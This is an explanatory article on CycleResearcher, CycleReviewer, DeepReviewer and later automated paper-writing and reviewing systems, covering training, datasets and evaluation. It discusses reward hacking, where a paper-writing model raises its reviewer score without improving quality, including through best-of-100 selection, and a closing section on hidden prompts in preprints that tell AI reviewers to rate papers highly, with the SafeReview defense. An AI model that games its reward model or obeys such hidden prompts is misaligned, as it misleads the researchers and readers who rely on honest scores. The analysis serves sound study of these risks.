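# CycleResearcher, DeepReviewer and Westlake University's work on automated research and peer review

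## How CycleResearcher was trained to write papers, 2024

CycleResearcher is a language model that writes machine-learning research papers. Yue Zhang's language-processing group at Westlake University in Hangzhou, China, and its collaborators released it in October 2024 together with CycleReviewer, a second model that reads a paper and produces the kind of reviews and scores a scientific conference would collect. To train CycleResearcher, the researchers had it write several drafts, used CycleReviewer to score them, and then adjusted CycleResearcher's parameters to make text like the best-rated draft more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, CycleResearcher is the policy model (the model being trained) and CycleReviewer is the reward model (the model that scores its outputs). The group later built DeepReviewer, a reviewing model that reasons in stages before it scores, and DeepScientist,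 which runs real experiments over weeks.

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu et al., 2024) describes the method. Yixuan Weng and Minjun Zhu share first authorship. Weng, Linyi Yang and Yue Zhang were at Westlake, and Zhu, Guangsheng Bao and Hongbo Zhang were at both Westlake and Zhejiang University. The remaining author, Jindong Wang, was at William & Mary in Virginia.

### Peer review and the AI Scientist

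Machine-learning researchers publish mostly through annual conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest, and its reviews are public. Several researchers read each submission, and each lists strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions and gives an overall score from 1 to 10. For its 2024 meeting, ICLR aimed for three good reviews per paper. An area chair, an experienced researcher responsible for a batch of submissions, moderated the discussion and recommended acceptance or rejection in a written meta-review. Senior area chairs each oversaw a few area chairs and tried to keep their decisions consistent. Authors could respond to the reviews and revise the paper before the decision. The conference accepted 31% of 7,304 submissions that year, according to Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*, a third-party tally. The average score was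 5.11 for all submissions and 6.44 for accepted papers.

Two months before CycleResearcher came out, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) presented a system that went from an idea to a reviewed paper without human help. The team came from Sakana AI, the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and two Canadian AI institutes. They trained no new model, and their system instead prompted existing ones, chiefly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given a small piece of working code, the model proposed research ideas and searched the literature to discard those too close to published work. A coding assistant then edited the code, ran up to five rounds of experiments and used its own notes to fill in a paper template section by section. Finally, a reviewer built on GPT-4o scored the paper. Each paper cost less than 15 dollars.

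The AI Scientist ran real but small experiments, and its write-ups needed checking. One paper reported a change in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower was better. It also named the wrong type of graphics processor, a detail the program had no way of knowing.

Lu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between the scores two human reviewers gave the same paper, across 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. One reviewer's score is therefore a poor predictor of another's, and a model trained to predict such scores is learning from a noisy target.

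In the AI Scientist, reviews did not change the model that wrote the papers. The design allowed the review scores of finished papers to inform later ideas, but in practice Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for the scores so they could run many papers in parallel. Weng and colleagues wanted the feedback to change the model itself. Companies that sell access to commercial models usually keep the parameters private, so outsiders can rewrite their prompts but cannot run their own reinforcement learning on the models. Weng and colleagues therefore started from open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Lu and colleagues had also tried two open models, but had only prompted them.

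### The two datasets

The group built Review-5k from ICLR 2024 submissions and their public reviews to train and test CycleReviewer. The paper lists 4,970 submissions, 4,189 for training and 781 for testing, while the conference slides of Weng and colleagues list 4,991, with over 16,000 reviewer comments. Each entry contains the text of a submission, two to six reviews and one meta-review. Each review has a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, an overall rating, and separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. The dataset includes rejected papers, so CycleReviewer was trained on what reviewers disliked as well as what they liked.

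CycleResearcher was trained on Research-14k, a dataset containing only accepted papers from seven major conferences in machine learning, language processing and computer vision between 2022 and 2024. Weng and colleagues looked up the works each paper cites and added their abstracts. They then used Mistral-Large-2, an open model from the French company Mistral, to extract an outline of each paper's motivation, main idea, method, experimental setup and results, and placed each part of the outline next to the section it belongs to. In each training example, the input is the cited works and their abstracts, and the output is the outline and main text. The output averages 28,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

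The dataset has 12,696 training samples and 802 test samples, and the test papers appeared later than the training papers. These counts do not quite match the other figures Weng and colleagues give. They first report collecting 7,725 papers, fewer than the final number of samples, and their slides list about 14,000 accepted papers.

### CycleReviewer, the reward model

CycleReviewer is Mistral-Large-2, with 123 billion parameters, after further training on Review-5k. A reward model often returns a bare number. CycleReviewer writes out a whole simulated review process, and the number comes from the text:

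1. The model receives the full text of a paper. It cannot see the figures, because it handles text only.
2. It writes the review of the harshest reviewer, with strengths, weaknesses, marks from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall score from 1 to 10. A 5 means borderline rejection and a 6 means close to acceptance.
3. It writes the next review, from a slightly kinder reviewer, and continues up to the most favorable one.
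4. It writes the summary and decision of a senior reviewer, who corresponds to the area chair.
5. The average of the overall scores becomes the paper's simulated review score.

Weng and colleagues ordered the reviews from harsh to kind to get a range of opinions, since a model that writes several reviews of one paper may otherwise repeat itself. This makes the process less realistic, because CycleReviewer writes its reviews in sequence, while human reviewers form their first opinions separately. The spread between the lowest and highest scores is also partly a product of the format, because the model learned from reviews sorted by rating.

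### CycleResearcher, the policy model

The group trained CycleResearcher in three sizes, each from a different open model: Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion parameters (12B), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion (72B), and Mistral-Large-2 with 123 billion (123B). The first stage was supervised training, in which each model learned to predict the next token of the papers in Research-14k. According to slides by Weng and colleagues, this stage took about a month on four machines with eight H100 processors each.

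After this stage, the model can write a paper from a bibliography file that includes the abstract of each cited work. It first outlines the motivation and main idea, then writes the title, abstract, introduction and method. Next, it outlines the experiments and their results and expands this outline into the experimental section, with a discussion. It then writes an analysis of the results and a conclusion. The paper is in LaTeX, the field's typesetting format. Alternating between outlines and prose keeps a long paper coherent, because the model writes each part from a plan it has just made.

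The model writes the results section as it writes the rest of the paper, by predicting plausible text, without running any experiments. Weng and colleagues required this during training and state that all experimental results in the generated papers "were fabricated by the CycleResearcher model". Their project website calls the results "entirely fictional". To get the original 12B model from WestlakeNLP, the group's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users must tick a box confirming that its experimental results are simulated.

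The reason was that training needed thousands of complete drafts, and running a real experiment for each would have slowed it enormously. In one example in the paper, CycleResearcher planned the experiments and the AI Scientist's code, running on OpenAI's o1-preview model, carried them out. This took six hours on a single-processor server and cost about 20 dollars. A training round used roughly 4,150 drafts, so at the same rate, real experiments for one round would have taken about 25,000 server-hours and cost about 83,000 dollars. A large company could have managed that, but it would have been a heavy addition to an academic project, and Weng and colleagues left running the experiments to future work.

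Users don't have to use CycleResearcher the way it was trained. WestlakeNLP's *CycleResearcher* (2024), the download page for a version of the 12B model with extra safety training, instructs users to request the experimental setup first, and the results section only after someone has supplied measured results. CycleResearcher then does the planning and writing, while people or other software run the experiments. However, it still learned to analyze results in a training loop where it made up the numbers.

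### The training loop

Supervised training taught CycleResearcher to imitate accepted papers, and the second stage was meant to teach it which of its own drafts were better. Weng and colleagues took 4,152 recent machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv and kept only the reference lists. For each list, CycleResearcher wrote three drafts, choosing words with some randomness so that the drafts differed. CycleReviewer scored all three, and the drafts with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same input with one marked as better.

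If the three drafts score 4.8, 5.4 and 5.9, the 5.9 draft becomes the better one in the pair, the 4.8 draft becomes the worse one, and the middle draft is not used. The size of the gap doesn't affect how much the pair counts, so three drafts scoring 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 would also give one pair with the same weight.

To turn such pairs into a change in the parameters, the group used Simple Preference Optimization, or SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had published in May. An older and widely used method, Direct Preference Optimization, compares the model in training with a second, frozen copy of itself. SimPO needs no copy, which saves memory and computation, and both were scarce with models of up to 123 billion parameters and papers of many thousand tokens. Weng and colleagues added a term of their own choice to the SimPO loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For a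 single preference pair the combined loss is as follows, and training works on its average over the pairs:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta a_w-\beta a_l-\gamma\big)-\lambda\log p_w,\qquad a_w=\frac{\log p_w}{n_w},\quad a_l=\frac{\log p_l}{n_l}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $p_w$ is the probability that the policy model, given the reference list, assigns to the better draft ("winning"), and $p_l$ is the probability it assigns to the worse one ("losing").
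- $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the two drafts in tokens.
- $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the two drafts.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number $z$ into the range from 0 to 1.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference between the drafts counts, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better draft should lead.
- $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term.

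Each additional token lowers a text's probability, so if the formula summed log-probabilities without dividing by length, a long draft would score lower than a short one whatever its content. Meng and colleagues found that models trained without the division drift toward longer and poorer text. With the division, the first part of the formula compares average log-probabilities per token.

Weng and colleagues give no values for $\beta$, $\gamma$ or $\lambda$. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, so this example uses $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$. If the model gives the 5.9 draft an average log-probability of −1.10 per token and the 4.8 draft −1.20, the bracket after $\sigma$ is 2 × (−1.10) − 2 × (−1.20) − 0.5 = −0.3, and the first part of the loss is −log σ(−0.3), about 0.85. The model already gives the better draft a higher average log-probability,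 but the difference, multiplied by $\beta$, is only 0.2, which is less than the margin $\gamma$. If an update changes the averages to −1.00 and −1.40, the bracket rises to +0.3 and the first part of the loss falls to about 0.55.

The first part of the loss depends only on the difference between the two drafts' averages. Averages of −1.50 and −1.90 would also give 0.55, although both drafts would then be less likely than before and the model could be losing its ability to write fluently. The added term counters this by growing when the better draft becomes less likely. Weng and colleagues took the idea from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) and report that without the term, the model repeated itself and made serious errors.

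The term in *CycleResearcher* differs from Pang and colleagues' version only in that it is not divided by the length of the text. For a draft of 18,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.10 per token, the undivided term is 19,800 before $\lambda$ scales it, compared with 0.85 for the first part of the loss. Either $\lambda$ was tiny or the group's code does divide by length.

After one pass over the pairs, the updated model wrote new drafts, CycleReviewer scored them, and the next round began. Each round used a third of the data, about 1,384 pairs, to avoid overfitting (learning the particular examples too closely). New drafts keep the comparison relevant, since training on pairs from an early version of the model might teach a later version to avoid mistakes it no longer makes. CycleReviewer stayed fixed, which makes reward hacking possible, where the score rises without the quality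 improving.

Because of memory limits, Weng and colleagues cut off the texts in each pair at 18,000 tokens for the 12B model and at 10,000 for the two larger ones in this stage. If the drafts were about as long as the papers in Research-14k, the larger models learned from roughly the first third of each draft, which would be mostly introduction and method. However, the score was for the whole paper, including its invented results.

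CycleResearcher also never received the text of its reviews. CycleReviewer wrote pages of criticism for each draft, but the training signal was only which draft had the higher average score. Weng and colleagues describe the loop as a cycle of research, review and revision, and the abstract of *CycleResearcher* on ICLR's 2025 site uses the phrase "paper refinement", but the loop revised the model and no draft was sent back for correction.

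The loop never checked whether a paper's claims were true. ICLR asks its human reviewers to judge whether results are correct and scientifically rigorous, and lets them request further experiments. Reviewers seldom rerun the work, so they too depend largely on the text, but they can normally assume that an experiment took place and that they could ask the authors about it. CycleReviewer learned its scoring from reviews written under that assumption, then applied it to papers whose experiments had never been run. An invented table could raise a draft's score if it looked convincing. Lu and colleagues could compare the main numbers in a paper by the AI Scientist with the experimental logs, and found that they matched, but the drafts used to train CycleResearcher had no logs to compare.

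## What the first tests showed, October 2024 to ICLR 2025

Weng and colleagues first compared CycleReviewer's scores with those of ICLR's human reviewers. They then had CycleReviewer score CycleResearcher's papers, and asked three human experts to score a small selection of them.

### CycleReviewer and the human reviewers

Nobody knows the true quality of a conference submission, so Weng and colleagues estimated reviewers' errors with a measure called proxy error. They set aside one reviewer's score and treated the average of the other reviewers' scores for the same paper as the correct score. Suppose four reviewers gave a paper 3, 5, 6 and 8. Setting aside the 3 leaves an average of 6.33, so that reviewer's error is 3.33. If CycleReviewer gave the paper 5.5, its error against the same average would be 0.83. The mean absolute error is the average of these errors over all test papers. The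 mean squared error averages their squares, so large errors count for more.

The results for the Review-5k test papers were as follows. The commercial models are those of 2024, prompted to review without further training.

| Reviewer | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Correct accept/reject decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 0.92 | 1.43 | 74.24% |
| Individual human reviewer | 1.16 | 2.34 | 75.40% |
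| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.34 | 3.02 | 50.98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.53 | 3.44 | 53.06% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.23 | 6.40 | 48.05% |
| GPT-4o | 2.24 | 6.61 | 52.58% |

CycleReviewer came closer to the other reviewers' average score than a single human did, and its decisions were about as accurate as a human's. The commercial models did much worse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seem to have given nearly every paper the same verdict. Their macro F1, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, is almost exactly what a constant verdict would produce.

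The abstract reports a 26.89% reduction in absolute error for CycleReviewer, and the paper reports a 48.77% reduction in squared error, but the figures in the table work out to about 21% and 39%. Weng and colleagues also measured CycleReviewer against the average of all the reviewers, with absolute and squared errors of 0.87 and 1.25. Comparing these with the human figures gives reductions of 25% and 47%, which are closer but still don't match, and it would compare errors measured against two different targets. A later correction to the table doesn't explain the mismatch, because the project website, which kept the wording of the first version, shows the same table and percentages.

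### Why proxy error favors cautious scores

Weng and colleagues argue that the noise in the substitute adds the same amount to every reviewer's squared error, so the reviewer with the lower error is still the better estimator of quality. That is true if the reviewers' errors are independent. But a reviewer can have a low squared error without being able to tell good papers from bad ones.

A simple model, which is an illustration and not part of the paper, shows how. Suppose each score is the paper's true quality plus a random error. Quality varies between papers with variance $q$, the reviewers' errors have variance $v$, and each paper has four reviewers. One reviewer is a human who reads the paper, and the other gives every paper the overall average score without reading anything. Their expected squared errors are:

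$$\text{human reviewer: } v+\frac{v}{3}\qquad\qquad\text{constant guess: } q+\frac{v}{3}$$

The $v/3$ in both is the noise left after averaging three other reviewers' scores. The constant guess has the lower error whenever $q$ is smaller than $v$, that is, when reviewers of the same paper disagree more than papers differ in quality.

Machine-learning reviewing probably meets that condition. In this model the correlation between two reviewers' scores is $q/(q+v)$, which is below 0.5 whenever $q$ is smaller than $v$, and Lu and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.14. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.41 between one reviewer's score and the average of the others for a sample of ICLR 2024 papers. With four reviewers, this implies that $q$ is about 0.43 times $v$. The human squared error of 2.34 implies that $v$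 is about 1.76, so the constant guess would have an error of about 1.34, slightly better than CycleReviewer's 1.43. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples of papers and the number of reviewers varied.

CycleReviewer gave the right verdict on 74% of these papers, so it was doing more than guessing, since the same verdict for every paper would have been right about half the time. But its decisions were only as accurate as a single human's, and its apparent advantage over humans comes from the measure that favors caution. CycleReviewer's score is also an average over a simulated panel, which removes extremes, while the human score is one person's.

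Correlation is a harder test, because guessing the same score for every paper produces no correlation. On the same ICLR 2024 sample, *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* reports correlations of 0.33 for a model trained to predict review scores and 0.16 for the AI Scientist's reviewer, both below the human 0.41. The table for CycleReviewer does not include a correlation.

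Later studies found flattened scores in other language models too. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), ICLR papers that humans rated 3.5 on average got about 2.5 points more from the model, while papers rated 7.5 got about 0.3 less. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that in reviews written entirely by language models, the marks for soundness, presentation and contribution barely rose with paper quality.

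Proxy error also doesn't measure the quality of the written criticism, which is most of what authors get from a review. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture the consistency of scores and not the full complexity of expert review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals was correct, significant and backed by evidence. The study concludes that AI reviewers can complement human ones but not replace them. CycleReviewer's written criticism had no comparable test in 2024.

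### Simulated scores for CycleResearcher's papers

CycleReviewer next scored papers by CycleResearcher, the AI Scientist and human researchers. The human papers were 955 preprints posted in September 2024 and the accepted papers in the Research-14k test set.

| Papers | Average simulated score | Accepted by CycleReviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | not given |
| CycleResearcher 72B | 5.38 | 33.64% |
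| CycleResearcher 12B | 5.36 | 35.13% |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | 29.63% |
| CycleResearcher 123B | 5.15 | 24.28% |
| AI Scientist (ten papers) | 4.31 | 0% |

Two of the three versions scored slightly above the preprints, and all three scored well above the AI Scientist. Weng and colleagues list an acceptance rate of 100% for the accepted papers, but this reflects the conferences' decisions. It is unknown how many of these papers CycleReviewer would have accepted.

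CycleReviewer's scores cover a narrow range. It scored accepted papers an average of only 0.45 points above preprints, whereas human reviewers in the group's ICLR 2024 data scored accepted papers about 0.9 points above submissions as a whole. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the groups of papers differ, but they suggest that CycleReviewer pulls scores toward the middle. The 0.12-point difference between CycleResearcher 12B and the preprints is therefore hard to interpret.

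On a scale from 1 to 4, CycleReviewer gave the 12B model's papers 2.71 for soundness, the preprints 2.70 and the AI Scientist's papers 2.48. CycleResearcher had invented all its results, while the AI Scientist had run its experiments, so CycleReviewer was scoring how sound a paper looked on the page. CycleResearcher's papers also looked better because it starts from a bibliography. They cited 37.8 works on average, compared with 8.2 for the AI Scientist's.

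Weng and colleagues tested how much each part of the 12B model's training contributed by removing the parts one at a time. Supervised training alone gave an average score of 5.12, so the second stage added only 0.24. A single round of preference training, without new drafts between rounds, gave 5.21. Keeping the second stage but dropping the term that protects fluency lowered the score to 4.91 and the acceptance rate to 12.03%, worse than with no second stage.

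Weng and colleagues toned down their claims before publication. In the first version's abstract, they wrote that language models "can surpass expert-level performance in research evaluation" and that CycleResearcher's papers surpassed the preprint level. In the abstract on ICLR's site, they wrote of the potential "to effectively assist expert-level research evaluation" and of "some competitiveness" in simulated scores. They kept the 26.89% figure. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2025 conference. *DeepReview* (2025), which introduced DeepReviewer, reproduces a review that rated the CycleResearcher paper 8 but warned that fabricated findings could mislead later researchers and that people could flood the field with low-quality papers.

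### Best-of-100 papers and three human experts

A user can generate many papers with CycleResearcher and keep the one CycleReviewer rates highest. Weng and colleagues call this rejection sampling, though it is more commonly called best-of-N selection. With the 12B model, going from one paper to the best of 100 raised the average simulated score from 5.36 to 7.02, above the 5.69 for accepted conference papers. The harshest simulated reviewer's score rose from 3.52 to 6.01.

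In the human test, three language-processing researchers, all experienced conference reviewers, each read ten best-of-100 papers by CycleResearcher and ten papers by the AI Scientist, chosen to suit their interests. They saw only the main text, without author information, and had a week to score the papers under ICLR's 2024 guidelines. Weng and colleagues asked them to look closely at the experimental design and to flag flaws.

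| Papers | Overall (1–10) | Soundness (1–4) | Presentation (1–4) | Contribution (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher 12B, best of 100 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| AI Scientist | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The experts preferred CycleResearcher's papers to the AI Scientist's on every measure, so CycleReviewer's scores were not the only evidence of its lead. However, the 4.8 they gave CycleResearcher is below the average of about 5.5 for ICLR 2024 submissions in the group's data, and well below the 6.4 for accepted ones. Those averages came from ICLR's own reviewers, and the three experts rated no human-written papers, so part of the difference could be that the experts were stricter. The comparison with the AI Scientist is more reliable because the same people scored both.

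### Explaining the gap between 7.02 and 4.8

CycleReviewer rated the selected papers about 2.2 points higher than the experts did. Reward hacking is an obvious possible explanation. Weng and colleagues list it among their limitations, noting that because CycleReviewer stayed fixed, CycleResearcher could have learned superficial writing habits that CycleReviewer overrates. They planned to update the two models together in future work.

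The AI Scientist's papers help to separate the causes. CycleReviewer gave them 4.31 and the experts gave them 3.6, a gap of about 0.7. Nobody had trained the AI Scientist on CycleReviewer's scores, so the gap must have another cause, such as strict experts or a reviewing model that is generous to machine-written papers. In the simulations of *LLM-REVal* (2025), language-model reviewers gave papers by language models 6.21 on average and human papers 5.94. But a simple preference for its own style does not fit CycleReviewer's scores well, because the 123B version of CycleResearcher, which has the same base model as CycleReviewer, scored lowest of the three versions.

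Subtracting 0.7 from the 5.36 that an unselected CycleResearcher paper received gives about 4.7, close to the experts' 4.8. This rough estimate suggests that choosing the best of 100 added 1.66 points to the simulated score but almost nothing to the experts' score. The test can't confirm this because the experts read no unselected papers and the numbers are small.

If the estimate is right, most of the gap is reward hacking through selection rather than through training. Among 100 papers, some will score too high by chance, and picking the highest score tends to pick one of those, even if CycleResearcher never learned to game the scores. If simulated scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.66, the best of 100 will on average score 1.66 above the mean.

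Later work gives reasons to distrust the highest score. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that extends an existing paper with real experiments. For one topic, the researchers chose a draft that DeepReviewer had scored 6 because the drafts scoring 6.25 and 6.50 contained more false numbers and claims. Wording alone can also raise a score. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions without changing the reported science. Placing more emphasis on favorable comparisons raised scores by up to 0.93 points.

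### The second reward model

To address the worry about reward hacking, Weng and colleagues trained a second reward model on the Review-5k test set, which CycleReviewer had not learned from, and used it to score CycleResearcher's papers. The average score fell from 5.36 to 5.29, and the acceptance rate fell from 31.07% to 28.65%. They concluded that CycleResearcher had learned "genuine research capabilities". They give the drop in the average as 0.14 in the text, but it is 0.07 in the table. The 31.07% also differs from the 35.13% acceptance rate in the main results.

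Either drop is small, and the test makes it unlikely that CycleResearcher was exploiting a quirk of one trained model, but it can't rule out weaknesses that the two judges share. Both are versions of Mistral-Large-2, and both were trained on ICLR 2024 reviews. If both score a convincing invented table as if it were evidence, they will agree. They could also agree because models trained on these reviews tend to give scores a little above 5. The 5.36 is also the score for ordinary papers, not for the best-of-100 papers that scored 7.02. Weng and colleagues do not report rescoring those papers with the second model, which would have shown how much of their 7.02 score remained.

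*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* used DeepReviewer-14B, which is built on Microsoft's Phi-4, a different base model from CycleReviewer's, to score papers that the developers of several systems had made public. Its scores were lower than CycleReviewer's. Six papers by CycleResearcher 12B averaged 3.92, with a range from 3.00 to 5.00, and ten by the AI Scientist averaged 3.30. DeepReviewer may give lower scores in general, but CycleResearcher's lead also shrank, from about 1.05 points under CycleReviewer to 0.62. The papers were few and may not be typical, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the lead.

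### The paper with real experiments

One paper, *Unveiling Generalization Gaps*, reports real experiments, which OpenAI's o1-preview coded and ran in six hours for about 20 dollars. The paper is about grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to handle new ones. CycleResearcher 12B wrote everything up to the method section and planned six groups of experiments. After o1-preview ran them, CycleResearcher received the measurements and figures and wrote the rest.

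The arrangement produced a complete paper, but CycleResearcher misread some of the measured results. It wrote that random and "structured" starting weights led to a larger gap between training and validation loss than tuned ones, but in the table beside that sentence the tuned weights have the largest gap, about 14.1, compared with 7.4 for the random weights and 5.2 for the structured ones. It also wrote that weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, improved validation accuracy, but in the table that accuracy falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. One paper can't show how common such errors are.

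In June 2025, several members of the group took up the missing experiments. In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argued that automated research systems fail unless they can carry out the work they propose.

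## DeepReviewer, DeepScientist and their successors, 2025 to 2026

CycleReviewer wrote its reviews without searching the literature or checking its own criticisms. In March 2025 the group released DeepReviewer, a smaller model that can do both before it scores a paper. *DeepReview*, the paper describing the model, appeared that summer at ACL, the main conference in natural language processing.

### How DeepReviewer reviews a paper

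Public reviews contain the reviewers' conclusions but little of their reasoning, so the group had other language models reconstruct it. They started from 18,976 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025, together with the reviews, the authors' replies (called rebuttals) and the decisions. The models then added three stages of reasoning:

1. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B wrote three questions about what was new in the paper. A smaller Qwen model turned them into search terms, which brought up about 60 papers on the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from scientific literature, picked the ten most relevant and wrote a report on the paper's novelty.
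2. Qwen rewrote each human review in the light of the authors' rebuttal. If a reviewer had complained about a missing comparison and the authors had then supplied it, for example, the complaint could become a specific suggestion.
3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking looked in the paper for evidence supporting each criticism and gave each one a confidence level. Qwen then wrote a new meta-review from the original one, the reviewers' comments and the results of this check.

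The training set has 13,378 samples, and the group kept 1,286 more papers for testing. They trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to produce the reasoning and the final review.

Users choose between three modes. Fast mode skips the reasoning and writes the final review in about 3,000 tokens. Standard mode adds the second and third stages and takes about 8,000 tokens. Best mode also searches the literature, and takes about 14,500. Going from Fast to Best raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.326 to 0.355, a small gain for almost five times as much text. (A rank correlation is 1 if the model puts papers in the same order as the human reviewers, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.)

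DeepReviewer's training examples contained criticisms from human reviewers, which the authors had answered and a separate model had checked. When DeepReviewer reviews a new paper, it lacks this information, so it has to generate the reviewers' comments and check them itself.

### Scores and decisions

The group compared DeepReviewer with two smaller versions of CycleReviewer, both trained only on ICLR 2024 reviews. The last row of the table gives the result of rejecting every paper, calculated from the test papers' acceptance rates.

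| Reviewer | Squared error, 2024 | Rank correlation, 2024 | Correct decisions, 2024 | Squared error, 2025 | Rank correlation, 2025 | Correct decisions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer 14B | 1.31 | 0.36 | 64.1% | 1.34 | 0.40 | 68.8% |
| CycleReviewer 70B | 2.49 | 0.34 | 63.0% | 2.43 | 0.27 | 67.8% |
| CycleReviewer 8B | 2.89 | 0.28 | 63.5% | 2.45 | 0.28 | 67.8% |
| Reject every paper | – | – | 56.3% | – | – | 68.9% |

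DeepReviewer roughly halved the squared error, but cautious scores do well on this measure, as they did for CycleReviewer. Under the same simple model of reviewer noise, giving every ICLR 2024 paper the average score would produce a squared error of about 1.2, slightly lower than DeepReviewer's 1.31. Rank correlation is better evidence, and by that measure DeepReviewer barely beat the 70B CycleReviewer for 2024 but clearly beat it for 2025, perhaps partly because only DeepReviewer had trained on 2025 reviews.

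DeepReviewer predicted ICLR 2025 decisions with 68.8% accuracy, which is no better than rejecting every paper. Its F1 score of 0.62 was higher than rejecting every paper would get, because it identified some of the accepted papers. That baseline would score about 0.41 if the group used macro F1, as they had for CycleReviewer.

CycleReviewer's original accuracy of 74% came from its 123B version. In *RubricReviewer*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that version on 200 ICLR 2025 papers, and it made the right decision on only 54.5%. DeepReviewer reached 66.5%. The AI Scientist's reviewer, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had the same accuracy as DeepReviewer but a squared error of 5.8, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its decisions alone.

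The group used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as a judge to compare the written reviews. On ICLR 2024 papers, it preferred DeepReviewer's review in 88% of comparisons with the AI Scientist's reviewer, which ran on OpenAI's o1, and preferred the o1 review in 7%. DeepReviewer's advantage was largest for constructive value and depth. On technical accuracy, it won 25% of comparisons and lost 12%, and the rest were ties.

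The same Gemini model had helped write DeepReviewer's training data, so it may have been judging text similar in style to its own. The group defend using it as the judge by noting that it rated DeepReviewer's reviews higher than those from the AI Scientist's reviewer running on Gemini, by 59% to 26%. But DeepReviewer was trained partly on Gemini's text, so it could also benefit from a bias toward Gemini's style. The survey of earlier systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) lists neither human evaluation nor papers from outside machine learning for DeepReviewer.

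### Newer reviewing systems

By 2026, several newer systems had beaten DeepReviewer. Google's ScholarPeer divides the work among several agents, which are language models with separate instructions and tools. One writes a short history of the subfield, another searches for comparisons missing from the paper, and others ask and answer skeptical questions about it. In *ScholarPeer*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 1,786 ICLR submissions, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Claude preferred ScholarPeer's review to DeepReviewer's in 90.5% of cases. ScholarPeer's reviews averaged 597 words and DeepReviewer's 2,156, so a preference for longer reviews doesn't explain the result. Human experts also preferred ScholarPeer, though they compared it with DeepReviewer on only 20 papers.

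ScholarPeer's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.36 for DeepReviewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model ScholarPeer runs on, reached 0.37 on its own, with no training on reviews. General-purpose models had therefore caught up with DeepReviewer at ranking papers within about a year.

Goyal and colleagues also generated three reviews of each paper and measured how much they differed, on a scale where 0 means no difference in meaning. DeepReviewer scored 0.02, ScholarPeer 0.31 and human reviewers 0.43. Running DeepReviewer several times is thus a poor substitute for asking several people. According to the judge's notes, DeepReviewer's reviews often criticized papers for omitting details they had included, an error the third stage should have caught.

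In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested more directly whether automated reviewers notice mistakes, using 115 papers that each contained one planted logical error. Their system, also called ProReviewer, keeps a log of the paper's claims and of open questions, updates it while reading, and uses it to decide which section to read next. Its reviews mentioned 27% of the planted errors, compared with 5% for a model trained with DeepReviewer's method and 2% for one trained with CycleReviewer's. All three were trained on the same data and the same 8-billion-parameter base model, so the results compare the methods and not the released models. Such low rates are a serious problem for a reward model, because a writing model can earn a high score for a paper whose conclusions contradict its results.

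RubricReviewer, built by Guo and colleagues, first writes about 54 criteria for each paper and then judges the paper on each. It made the right decision on 71.0% of their 200 papers, the best result in their comparison. If those papers had the same acceptance rate as the full ICLR 2025 test set, rejecting all of them would have been right about 69% of the time.

### Hidden prompts and SafeReview

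In 2025, readers found preprints containing hidden prompts, text that people can't see but that tells an AI reviewer to rate the paper well. The group had already tested DeepReviewer against similar instructions, which raised its average rating from 5.38 to 5.69 and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 4.23 to 8.49. The group had not trained DeepReviewer to resist such attacks, and they credit its resistance to its reasoning in stages. Intensive training on one task may also have made the model less likely to follow unrelated instructions.

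DeepReviewer did worse against attacks that another model had learned to optimize. For SafeReview, a defense released in 2026, the group trained two models against each other. The attacker learned to write hidden prompts that raise scores. The defender, which started as DeepReviewer, learned from preference pairs to give a paper the same review with or without the hidden prompt. The two models took turns training over several rounds, so the defender kept facing new attacks.

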